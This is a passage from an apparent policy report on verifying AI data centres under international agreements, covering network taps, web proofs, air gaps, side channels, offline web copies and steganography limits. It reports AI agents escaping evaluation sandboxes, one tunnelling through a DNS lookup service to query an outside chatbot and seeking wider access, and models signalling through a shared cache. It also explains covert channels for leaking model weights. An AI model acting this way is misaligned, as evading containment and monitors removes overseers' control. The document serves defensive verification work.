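Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Over a year, the prover would store 1,260 petabytes of traffic and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. At early 2026 prices, disks for the prover's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging. The tokens alone would take about 14 petabytes.

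The record of web pages cannot be shrunk in the same way, because nobody can regenerate the pages later. At the 1 GB per second assumed earlier, they would fill about 32 petabytes a year, more than the tokens would. The disks would still cost only about €560,000, so storage is unlikely to be the obstacle.

A bigger concern is that nobody has tested the design beyond a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues ran that simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s. Most of the parts already exist. Other researchers have built active wardens for links of that speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

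Baker and colleagues would use taps mainly on the traffic between chips. They expect that a determined state could get around them until research has made substantial progress, so they treat taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

### What a record makes possible

A record lets the verifier replay the model's turns on the text that arrived. However, the recording device sits behind the gateway that decrypts the traffic, and the prover runs that gateway. The record therefore shows which page reached the AI servers but not which website sent it, since the gateway could have swapped the page before the device recorded it.

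A record also lets the verifier screen responses later. A prover that hides data in a photograph has to evade every detection program the verifier might run while the record exists, including programs not yet written. The verifier can also compare copies. If 50 agents downloaded the same photograph within an hour and one copy has slightly different colours, the verifier should check that copy for hidden data.

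Later screening can deter cheating, but it cannot recover model weights that have already been leaked. It may also never detect a well-encrypted message hidden in camera noise.

### Matching records from both ends

If the reply comes from another monitored data centre, the verifier can replay the sender's computation. Taps at both ends also record the transfer, so matching hashes show that nothing changed on the way, and a hash that appears at only one end reveals a gap. The hashes match only if both taps group the data in the same way. Rewritten headers do not affect the hashes, because the device hashes only the contents.

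This arrangement would suit an agent that consults an AI model at another declared site. Most websites will never have such a tap, but an ordinary service could provide a second record by signing a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, called Sello. The service that receives an agent's call records the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts this receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The owner later compares the receipts with the agent's own record, and a receipt with no matching entry reveals a call that the agent left out.

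Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. The main difficulty is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. The set of receipts may also be incomplete, because a log operator can return only ten out of twenty and those ten will still pass every cryptographic check. A network tap would help because it records each call whether or not there is a receipt for it.

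The value of a receipt depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. This exposes a model that invents a tool result, because the model has no access to the signing key. But the prover runs that software, so a dishonest prover could sign receipts for false results.

Some AI companies already sign parts of their models' output. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google attaches a signature to tool calls from its Gemini 3 models, and that Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. The signature lets Google confirm that the conversation is intact. A version that outsiders could check would have to be specified further, and it would still cover only the model's call, not the website's reply.

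### Proving which website sent a page

Most websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, the site proves its identity with a digital signature, and then both sides agree on secret keys that they use for the rest of the connection. Because the visitor has the same keys as the site, the visitor can forge a page that appears to come from it, as Zhang, Maram and colleagues explain in *DECO* (2019). A prover therefore can't prove what a site sent by saving an encrypted session and later handing over the keys.

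A web proof solves this problem by withholding part of the keys from the prover until it can no longer forge anything. In DECO, the process has five steps:

1. The prover and the verifier open the connection together, and each receives only a share of the secret keys. The website sees one ordinary visitor.
2. They build the encrypted request through multi-party computation, a technique for calculating with secret numbers without revealing them to each other.
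3. The encrypted reply arrives, and the prover commits to it.
4. The verifier releases its share of the keys. The prover can now check and read the reply but can no longer change it.
5. The prover reveals all or part of the reply, or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge, such as that a fare was below €50.

The website does not have to cooperate or change its software. TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, uses a similar method. Its *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method it now also offers, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the prover and the website and keeps a copy. The prover knows the keys, but the verifier already holds the traffic, so the prover only has to prove that its keys match that traffic.

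The faster mode is secure only if nobody can tamper with the connection between the verifier and the website. Otherwise, a prover could give the keys to an accomplice on that connection, who would replace the page with a forged one. A state that controls its national network might well be able to do this. A tap that records encrypted traffic outside the data centre's gateway would have the same weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, recommends the joint method for high-stakes uses.

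Secure hardware can also sign a page that a program inside it has fetched, but the verifier must trust the chip. *πCreds* (2026) uses this approach so that one attestation can cover both the download and what an AI model concludes from it.

### What web proofs cost

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for proving a request of 1 KB and a reply of 2 KB:

| Prover's connection | Joint method | Proxy mode |
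|---|---|---|
| Home cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 seconds |

The joint method is slow mainly because the prover has to upload about 30 MB of cryptographic material before the connection starts. The size of the reply matters less, since proving 50 KB adds only a little over a second. In a later test by TLSNotary (2026), proving the reply added almost no time when the prover revealed all of it.

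Grigor and colleagues measured how much web proofs slow down calls to hosted language models. The first message typically took 15 to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, calls took roughly two to seven times as long, because each one sent the whole conversation again. Fetching data through secure hardware added about 1 to 20% to the time. Their trading agent took 5.8 seconds per decision when it used a web proof for its language model and 4.2 seconds when it used secure hardware.

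Such delays are acceptable for an agent that makes a few valuable decisions a day, but ordinary browsing involves far more data. The public service in these experiments accepted replies of up to 16 KB and the researchers' own server accepted 64 KB, while the earlier example assumed pages of 1 MB. At 1,000 pages a second, uploading 30 MB for each page would create 30 GB per second of outgoing traffic to certify 1 GB per second of pages. The uploads look random, so they could hide other data unless the verifier's half of the protocol ran inside the perimeter.

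The joint method is also hard to combine with random sampling, which works only if the prover does not know in advance what the verifier will check. The verifier must take part in a jointly opened connection from the start, so the prover knows which pages it will have to account for and can cheat on the others. Proxy mode avoids this problem because the verifier can copy all the traffic and later ask for proofs of a few sessions.

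Several companies run web-proof systems commercially, but the technology is still developing. PSE, which develops TLSNotary, has paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, according to its roadmap. Grigor and colleagues add that their proofs do not show when a page was fetched. A prover could therefore present an old page, though a tap's timestamp could fix that.

### Certifying the tool or the inputs

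A verifier might certify the software that produces the replies instead of certifying each reply. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that a tool server publish a signed document about itself at a standard web address, which an agent's software would check before using the server. Today's public servers do not publish such documents, so for now the agent's side has to vouch for the servers.

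A check on admission is little evidence of what happens later, so *ACLE-MCP* (2026) checks every call when the remote tool runs. The caller needs a temporary permit that limits the tool, the operation, the values passed and any further calls. The server's software must also have passed inspection. In the paper's tests, the full system blocked all six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or running steps in the wrong order, while simpler versions blocked only some.

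Signed software can still be malicious. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents and secretly keeps what it has seen. When a user later sends it an invoice, the tool sends an approved outside service a request that also contains a salary sheet from an earlier call. A security system from Meta blocked direct transfers to unapproved addresses but missed this leak in every trial. Aun and colleagues propose running each call in fresh copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to see. They detected no leaks in 153 attacks on this design. The design limits what a tool can send out but not what the outside service sends back.

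Another option is to certify everything that enters a protected program. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running hash of all outside inputs to a trusted execution environment, including their order. Users compute their own hash from the inputs they meant to send. If the two hashes differ, someone added or changed something. The method slowed the training of a small language model by 0.47%.

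The current version of EXIA works only if the verifier already knows the correct inputs, as with a public training data set. Nobody can compute the expected hash of a web page in advance. A verifier could perhaps compare EXIA's hash with a network tap's record instead. A match would show that the program received what came through the cable and nothing else, which would help establish that the declared inputs are complete.

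### A website run by the prover's accomplice

Suppose the fare-comparison site in the Vienna example belongs to an accomplice of the prover. The site shows real fares next to a photograph of a train, and the image file contains part of a secret model. Every method described here would accept the page.

| Method | What it establishes | What the accomplice can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | These data entered at this time | Send any data it likes |
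| Web proof | This website sent the data | Send any data under its own name |
| Signed receipt | The service signed this account of the exchange | Sign a false account, or a true one of a page with hidden data |
| Attested tool server | A known program produced the reply | Fill the program's database with hidden data |
| Input attestation | Only these inputs reached the protected program | Supply those inputs |

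The designers state this limit. Zhang and colleagues assume the website is honest and define its reply as the truth. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest.

Certification still makes cheating harder, because the prover can no longer present an accomplice's page as the railway's own. The accomplice has to use a website under its own name, and the verifier can investigate who owns that site and whether anyone else visits it. However, the prover could instead upload the photograph to a popular travel forum, and a web proof would then correctly show that the forum had sent it.

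Asking several sources helps against false information. If four independent sites show a fare of €48 and one shows €44, the verifier knows to check the €44 site. Figuera suggests a similar comparison of receipts from different services. But this does nothing against hidden data, since the photograph contains no claim to check against another website.

### What privacy and encryption rule out

A complete record of an agent's traffic contains passwords, customers' questions and emails from people who never agreed to any inspection, so the Secure Gateway Device gives the verifier only hashes. But the verifier can work out what was hashed if there are few possibilities to try. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up every reply in the resulting table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised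 chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens from its hash within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering many packets with each hash.

Public web pages are easier to guess than private text, because the verifier can download them too. If a hash covered only one page, the verifier could test likely pages against it and find out what the agents had been reading. Hashing several exchanges together would prevent this.

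If some traffic stays encrypted inside the data centre, the prover keeps the keys for later checks. Keys look random, so a prover that chooses its own can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys jointly, in the same way as the random values for packet headers.

When web proofs use proxy mode, the verifier learns every website that the agents visit, which a rival state could use to work out what the prover is researching. Websites can also see the verifier's address and may block it. The joint method avoids both problems but has the higher overhead described above.

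Both modes let the prover reveal part of a page and keep the rest secret. This protects a customer's name, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a prover could also quote a genuine passage out of context. For example, it could reveal the figure €48 without showing that it was the price of a different train. DECO counters this by also proving where in the page the passage appears. This proof cannot help a verifier that is looking for hidden data, because the prover would keep the photograph secret.

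## Can the tools be brought inside, or the connection narrowed?

A web proof shows which site sent a page but does not limit what the page contains. An operator can instead change what its agents can reach. The strictest option is to disconnect the data centre entirely. A milder option is to give agents a stored copy of the web, and the mildest is to keep a live connection but restrict what may pass through it.

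### Air gaps and one-way links

The machines in an air-gapped data centre read only what people carry in on disks, so a verifier can record a hash of each disk's contents when it arrives and later rerun any computation from the same files. An agent inside can still run code or query a database, and the verifier can recompute the results because every tool is local, but the agent cannot look up anything that people haven't brought in.

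Air-gapping is more practical for training than for inference. A developer can load the training data beforehand and carry the finished weights out afterwards, although someone has to check the outgoing disk, which can hold up to a terabyte. Customers would have to visit the building to use the model, and the developer's own staff would have to be there too. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and that he questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

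A less drastic option is a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. No software fault can reverse the flow, because the receiving end has nothing to transmit with. The sender gets no acknowledgement, so it has to send some data twice or add error-correcting codes in case some is lost.

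Whether a diode is tolerable depends on the task. The earlier weather simulation, which downloads new measurements every hour, could run behind an inward diode, and nothing could leave by that link. A web search could not run this way, because the query has to go out before the results can come in. A service with one diode in each direction can receive prompts and send replies, but diodes restrict only the direction of data, not its content. The replies could still hide the fraction of a bit per token that Rinberg and colleagues measured, and the prompts could contain anything.

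*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities along these lines, which would run trained models while protecting the weights, the algorithms and the users' data. The facilities aim for Security Level 5, which, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. The design divides each facility into strictly separated compartments and uses data diodes. Engineers would prove mathematically that the protocols between compartments meet their specifications. To keep the proofs manageable, each component would have only the features its purpose requires.

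RAND considers the technology ready to use but acknowledges three operating constraints: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These are severe for an agent, because its tools would have to be part of the fixed software. A calculator or a search through stored documents could qualify, but open-ended browsing or making a booking on someone else's website would not. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would help a verifier, who could examine the programs once and use the same versions in every replay.

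RAND's design protects a building's owner from outsiders, but under a treaty the owner is the party that might cheat. A prover could build every compartment as specified and then add a cable that isn't in the plans, so the verifier would have to inspect the building as well as the plans.

### Signals through walls and pipes

Even if a building has no undeclared cables, data can still leak through side channels, which are physical effects such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use. A prover might also hide transmitters inside its servers. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the data rates that researchers have achieved or that physics would allow, and suggests a defence for each channel.

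| Path | Rate | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at point-blank range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosures and jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m | Metal sheets and listening devices |
| Vibration through steel | 17 Mbit/s through about 6 cm | Gaps between racks, and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Electrical signals in power cables | Several Mbit/s with hidden modems, 1 kbit/s with software alone | Filters and added noise |
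| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (an estimate) | Grounding, and letting the water fall through air in a tank |

The defences rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate C at which anyone can send data through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. An enclosure reduces S, and a jammer increases N. Suppose a hidden transmitter can use a band of 1 GHz and the verifier wants to limit it to 1 kbit/s. The logarithm must then be at most one millionth, so the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 decibels. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, but an enclosure for AI servers needs openings for air, water, power and fibre, which make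 it leakier.

The verifier can jam a channel without hiding the prover's signals from itself, by generating the noise and subtracting it from its own sensor's readings. The prover cannot subtract the noise without knowing it in advance. Ordinary radios have reduced their own noise this way by a factor of about 8,000. The technique matters most for power cables, because commercial filters let low frequencies through. Over a bandwidth of 10 kHz, with the signal as strong as the noise, each cable could carry 10 kbit/s, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack unit could carry 640 kbit/s. Added noise could reduce each cable's rate to tens of bits per second.

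MIRI concludes that such retrofitted defences could limit hidden traffic to single-digit kilobits per second. At 5 kbit/s, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. The components for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, less than 1% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten randomly chosen racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

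The bound applies to each enclosure, though, and a large data centre would have hundreds. An eight-rack unit like the one MIRI considers contains 576 chips, so the 200,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples would need about 347 of them. If each leaked 5 kbit/s at the same time, the total would be 1.7 Mbit/s, and a terabyte would get past the enclosures in about 53 days. The data would still have to leave the guarded building, so the outer perimeter also has to be secure.

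These figures come from a three-week study of the literature, and nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype. MIRI also assumes that the prover will cheat only where it is unlikely to be caught. That assumption makes surprise inspections and undisclosed sensors valuable, but it would not hold for a government willing to risk exposure. The survey leaves open whether inspectors would find hardware that a capable state had hidden in its own supply chain.

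### A stored copy of the web

Agents can do much of their reading without a live website. An operator can download a large part of the web, build a search index over it, and keep both inside the perimeter. The tool result at each turn of an agent's run was o_t = E(y_t, z_t), where z_t was the state of the outside world and nobody could recover it afterwards. With a stored copy S, the equation becomes

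o_t = E(y_t, S)

If the operator commits to S before the run, a verifier with the same copy can recompute every search and every fetched page. The commitment also closes the inbound channel during the run, which replay could not do. H(O | C), the part of a reply that the verifier cannot predict, falls to zero once the verifier knows S.

A verifier can check a single page without having the whole copy. The operator hashes every page, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. For a copy of ten billion pages, the verifier needs that final hash and a further 34, about a kilobyte in all, to confirm that a given page was in the copy. To check a list of search results, the verifier has to rerun the search over the complete index, because a dishonest operator could have left out the page that belonged at the top.

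The search software also has to behave identically each time. Large search engines spread their index over many machines and may return whatever results have arrived by a deadline, so their answers depend on how busy the machines were. A repeatable version waits for every machine or records which ones replied. Code sandboxes likewise have to start each run from the same fingerprinted disk image, with a set clock and recorded random seeds. If an agent requests a page that is not in the copy, the tool must return a fixed error instead of fetching the page live.

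In the Vienna example, the verifier could previously recompute only one of the four tool results, the discount calculation. With a stored copy, it could also recompute the list of links and the fare page. However, the agent would choose the train using fares from the day the copy was made, and Friday's cheap tickets may have sold out since.

A stored copy of the web also lets a sealed facility repeat an agent's searches, which it could not do with the live web. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build such a facility together, as a data centre that each state has verified and that can run checks without exposing private data. They judge that rules about computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Copying the web would not shorten the work on the facility.

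How much an agent loses by working offline depends on the question. The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agent scored 13 points lower on medical questions when it had no search at all. A good stored copy should recover much of that loss, since medical textbooks and articles change slowly, but they did not test one. For questions about share prices or breaking news, a week-old copy may be no help.

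### Each new copy reopens the inbound problem

Someone has to supply the copy, and it is large enough to hide data in. A billion pages take up 3 TB as plain text, at 3 kB each, or a petabyte with pictures and scripts, at the 1 MB per page assumed earlier. If a prover could use 1% of the plain-text version for hidden data, it would have 30 GB, enough for seven of the 4 GB model updates described earlier. The same share of the version with pictures and scripts would hold ten complete sets of weights.

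The verifier is still better off with a copy than with live traffic, because a copy arrives once, on a known date, which leaves time to scan it, convert it to plain text and remove the pictures. Someone other than the prover can collect the pages. Two collectors can visit the same sites from different countries and discard whatever differs, which removes messages aimed at one visitor. However, a prover could publish its data openly and wait for the collectors to find it. Collecting only a random sample of pages would make this less reliable but wouldn't prevent it.

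Freezing the copy also prevents two-way communication with outside servers. A server run by an accomplice cannot answer an agent's question during a run, because its pages were fixed before the run began. Instructions for a secret job would have to arrive with a scheduled update. With monthly updates, the prover gets twelve chances a year to send instructions, and honest agents work with pages that are on average two weeks old. Daily updates would make the agents more useful but give the prover 365 chances a year.

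Some tools can't serve their purpose if an operator moves them inside. A replica of a railway's website can accept a booking and return a confirmation number, which is enough to train an agent or test whether it fills in the form correctly, but it can't reserve a seat on a real train. Similarly, an email has to reach a person outside, and a current price has to come from whoever sets it. Training and evaluation can therefore run on copies, but an agent that runs errands for people needs a real connection at some point.

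### OpenAI's offline web and the leak of September 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted this approach after its agents broke out of cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use internet tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined the other workloads one at a time. It reports great cost and delays to its research.

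OpenAI also built what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but none of these connect to live sites. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a research model got around its internet restrictions on September 20. The agent had to identify a person from clues about a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and found the test's data set in the stored copy of the web. The copy therefore contained the kind of leaked answers that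 a verifier would use an offline test to avoid. When searching the data set did not settle the question, the agent began testing its network access. A direct request to a public chatbot failed, but the service that looks up website addresses could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to pass questions to the chatbot.

After one test question came back with the right answer, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked how to get wider access to the web. OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), but the automatic stop did not work. A person ended the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until October 1,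 and abandoned training the model involved.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a policy of no live internet access in frontier training while alignment research, monitoring and internet security remain in their current state. OpenAI enforces the policy with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter around the whole cluster. Other developers have taken similar steps. Anthropic recently switched off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

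The cluster is still not completely isolated, because OpenAI's staff have to run and monitor their experiments from outside it. The company kept some connections for performance measurements, logs and logins. It then had teams of its strongest models attack the system, using hundreds of billions of tokens. They found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI adds that the models found no route they could easily use without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws.

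OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also covers communication between tasks that should have been isolated. In one experiment, two models in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that they shared. One model changed what the cache contained, and the other detected this by measuring how long its own data took to load. This side channel needs no hidden hardware, and a metal enclosure can't block it because both models run on the same machine.

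Outsiders have checked only part of this work. In a trial review early in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not confirmed the fixes.

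Isolation helps a verifier because almost any packet leaving an isolated cluster is suspicious. A network tap on OpenAI's outside connection would have recorded the September address look-ups, and they would have stood out in a cluster that should have been offline. The same look-ups from a data centre full of browsing agents would be lost among millions of others. OpenAI had an honest reason to close the gap, but a dishonest prover could leave one open on purpose and later call it a configuration error.

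### Approved destinations and fixed formats

An agent that has to act in the world can do so through a connection limited to approved destinations, with the operator's gateway blocking every other address. The verifier then has a list of recipients to investigate and can ask for signed receipts or monitoring at the few services that handle most of the traffic. The agent loses access to the rest of the web, such as a small hotel's own site or a forum where somebody has solved the same software problem.

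ChatGPT's code environment already works roughly this way. Willison (2026) found by experiment that ordinary programs inside it could not reach the internet, but could install software packages from a selection that OpenAI curates. A separate tool could download files from certain public addresses. Packages suit verification because each version is a fixed file with a hash, and a mirror inside the perimeter would make the download recomputable. Files fetched by the download tool raise all the difficulties of any other outside response.

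An approved destination may pass messages on to others. A forum or file-sharing site publishes what its users upload, so approving it in effect approves everyone who can read it. In September, OpenAI's agent similarly reached its chatbot through intermediaries that had other purposes. The list therefore has to exclude services that relay or publish free text, which include many of the most useful services.

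Fixed query formats reduce what an agent can put in a message to an approved site. Suppose the railway accepts only a departure station, a destination, a date and an hour. With 3,000 stations, 90 days and 24 hours, there are about 19 billion possible queries, so each query can carry up to 34 bits, about a tenth of the 344 bits that a free-text query of 20 tokens could carry. But 1,000 such queries a second could still carry 34 kbit/s, more than the 20 kbit/s assumed earlier for hidden data in searches. Replay limits this further by tying the query to what the customer asked, but it does not help if the customer is an accomplice who chooses the journeys to spell out a message.

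The operator can avoid the outgoing query by downloading every answer in advance. Fares for the 1,000 busiest routes over the next 90 days come to 90,000 records, or about 270 MB at 3 kB each. The agent then looks up the fare it needs from inside the perimeter, so nobody outside learns which journey the customer wanted. But much more data comes in, and the prices are only as fresh as the last download. The agent also still has to send each booking out individually.

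### Rewriting and human approval

An agent can hide information in the wording of a free-text query even when the query's meaning is innocent. A gateway could use a second model to rewrite each query in a standard form, so that "cheap trains Vienna Friday" and "lowest rail fare to Vienna on Friday" become the same string. If the rewriter had a million standard queries to choose from, each message could carry at most 20 bits, however the agent phrased it. The prover must not control the rewriter or its random seed, and the verifier should be able to replay the rewriter like any other model.

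Rewriting text works only when the exact wording does not matter. A programmer who searches for an error message needs every character, and a lawyer may need a quotation. Rewriting also leaves the meaning intact, so a query that names a secret project will still name it.

Human reviewers can judge what a message means, but they are slow. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per message, a data centre that sends 1,000 queries a second would need 30,000 reviewers on duty at all times. If one message in 10,000 is a purchase or an email to a stranger, three reviewers could handle those. Human approval therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences. A reviewer can see that a booking matches a customer's request, but not whether the choice of train encodes five bits of hidden information. A reviewer employed by the prover may also approve whatever the prover wants sent, while an inspector from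 a rival state would have to read private messages.

### Tracking where data came from

Some agent designs control the flow of data inside the agent instead of inspecting each message at the edge. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It splits the agent in two to protect an honest user from prompt injection.

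One model sees the user's request but never the content that tools return. It writes a short program that lists the steps: search for trains, extract the fares, apply the discount, book the cheapest. A second model reads the web pages and extracts the values the program needs, such as a price, but it has no access to tools. A page with a hidden instruction to email the user's card number can at worst make the second model report a wrong price, because the program has no step that sends an email and the second model cannot add one.

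An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. The card number may go to the railway but not to the comparison site. If the recipient's address came from a web page instead of the user, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user to confirm it.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, modestly below the 84% for an undefended agent. The drop is largest on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as "Do whatever my manager's email asks", because CaMeL cannot write the complete program before the email has been opened.

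Unlike ordinary agents, CaMeL would let a verifier recompute the plan without trusting any web page, because the plan is a program that depends only on the user's request, the model and the seed. The verifier could then rerun the interpreter on the recorded values to confirm that every call followed the rules. This is close to the stricter replay discussed earlier, in which a policy determines what the model may see when it writes a query.

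Some information still gets through. If the program fetches one page for each item in a private list, an outside server can count the requests and learn the list's length. The guarantees also assume that the user wrote an honest request. A dishonest prover can write the request, the program's rules and the labels itself, and allow a secret file to be sent to an accomplice's website. The interpreter would then send the file, and the replay would show that it had followed the rules. To guard against this, the verifier has to approve the rules before the run and check that the declared interpreter is the one that ran.

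## Can leakage be ruled out, and how much could an agreement tolerate?

Restrictions like CaMeL's narrow the paths by which data can cross the perimeter, but each leaves some paths open. Computer scientists have asked since the early 1970s whether it is possible to close every path, and several classic results suggest that it isn't, at least for a system that has to communicate with outsiders. None of these results concerns AI, and each rests on assumptions that may not hold for an agent with internet access.

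### Confining a program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), the oldest of these results, considers a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and needs to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write a file or send a message. Less obviously, it could encode data in the amount on the customer's bill, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. However faint the pattern is, a suitable code can use it to carry a message, though a fainter pattern carries the message more slowly.

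Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all of this. Lampson considers that rule quite impractical, because even the operating system counts as another program. His relaxed rule lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. A website on the open internet is neither trusted nor confined, so an agent that searches the web breaks even the relaxed rule.

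Lampson argued that somebody could write a trustworthy operating system by listing every channel that could leak data and blocking each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could show the list to be complete, even for a moderately complex system. For channels that have to stay open, he proposed that the customer decide in advance exactly what goes into them. An agent's user would then have to fix every search query before the run, which is possible for booking a train but not for open-ended research. Lampson's easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

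His customer could also choose an operating system to trust, which a verifier can't do in a monitored data centre because the prover supplies the operating system, the building and the staff.

### Hidden messages that pass inspection

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners who may exchange letters only if the warden can read them. They want to plan an escape, so they need to hide their messages in letters that look innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, explain that Simmons used this story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their locations.

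According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Americans planned to keep moving 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites. A sealed unit at each site would report "missile" or "no missile", with a checksum from a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. Simmons realised that the module could hide further information in the checksum. Ten bits would be enough to identify one site among 1,000. Some details are doubtful, since Simmons published his account 20 years later and a reader of the blog disputes its description of the treaty. The Americans never used the scheme, apparently because it cost too much.

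Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how a message can pass inspection and still carry a secret. The inspected country holds a key that decrypts each message, so it can confirm that the message contains only the agreed report. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and both produce ciphertexts that decrypt to the same correct report, so the inspection finds nothing. A receiver who knows both keys can tell which one the sender used, which reveals one extra bit.

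Digital signatures offer much more room. In one widely known scheme, by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y, where w and the prime p are public:

x = w^r mod p

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

Simmons replaces r with a hidden message. Anyone can still check the signature, but a receiver who knows u can recover the message by solving the second equation for r. The hidden message can be about as long as the visible one, and detecting it is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

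Inspecting the meaning of a data centre's outgoing traffic cannot rule out leakage if the traffic contains random numbers that the prover chose, because a single 256-bit number could carry an encryption key. The prover and the verifier can prevent this by generating such numbers jointly, as Cankaya and colleagues proposed for packet headers. They cannot jointly generate the random numbers that an outside website chooses and sends with every encrypted connection.

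### What the verifier knows about ordinary traffic

Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are unbreakable however powerful the opponent's computer is. Anderson and Petitcolas looked for a similar theory of hidden messages and concluded in 1998 that none existed. Such a theory is difficult because a well-hidden message must pass for ordinary traffic, and whether it does depends on how well the warden knows what ordinary traffic looks like.

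They illustrate this with an imaginary device that compresses photographs perfectly, leaving no redundancy. Every string of bits would then decompress into a plausible photograph. A sender could encrypt a message, run it through the decompressor and send the resulting picture, and the warden would have no grounds for suspicion. Real compression is imperfect, so senders have to alter existing pictures, and the alterations may be detectable.

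Anderson and Petitcolas also gave two reasons why a warden might be able to limit leakage. First, the more traffic the warden sees, the better it can estimate what is normal, so the rate at which a sender can safely hide data may fall, perhaps towards zero. Second, an active warden, like the one in the network-tap design, can overwrite hidden data. This reduces the hidden channel, but removes it completely only if a message's meaning can be cleanly separated from the rest of the message.

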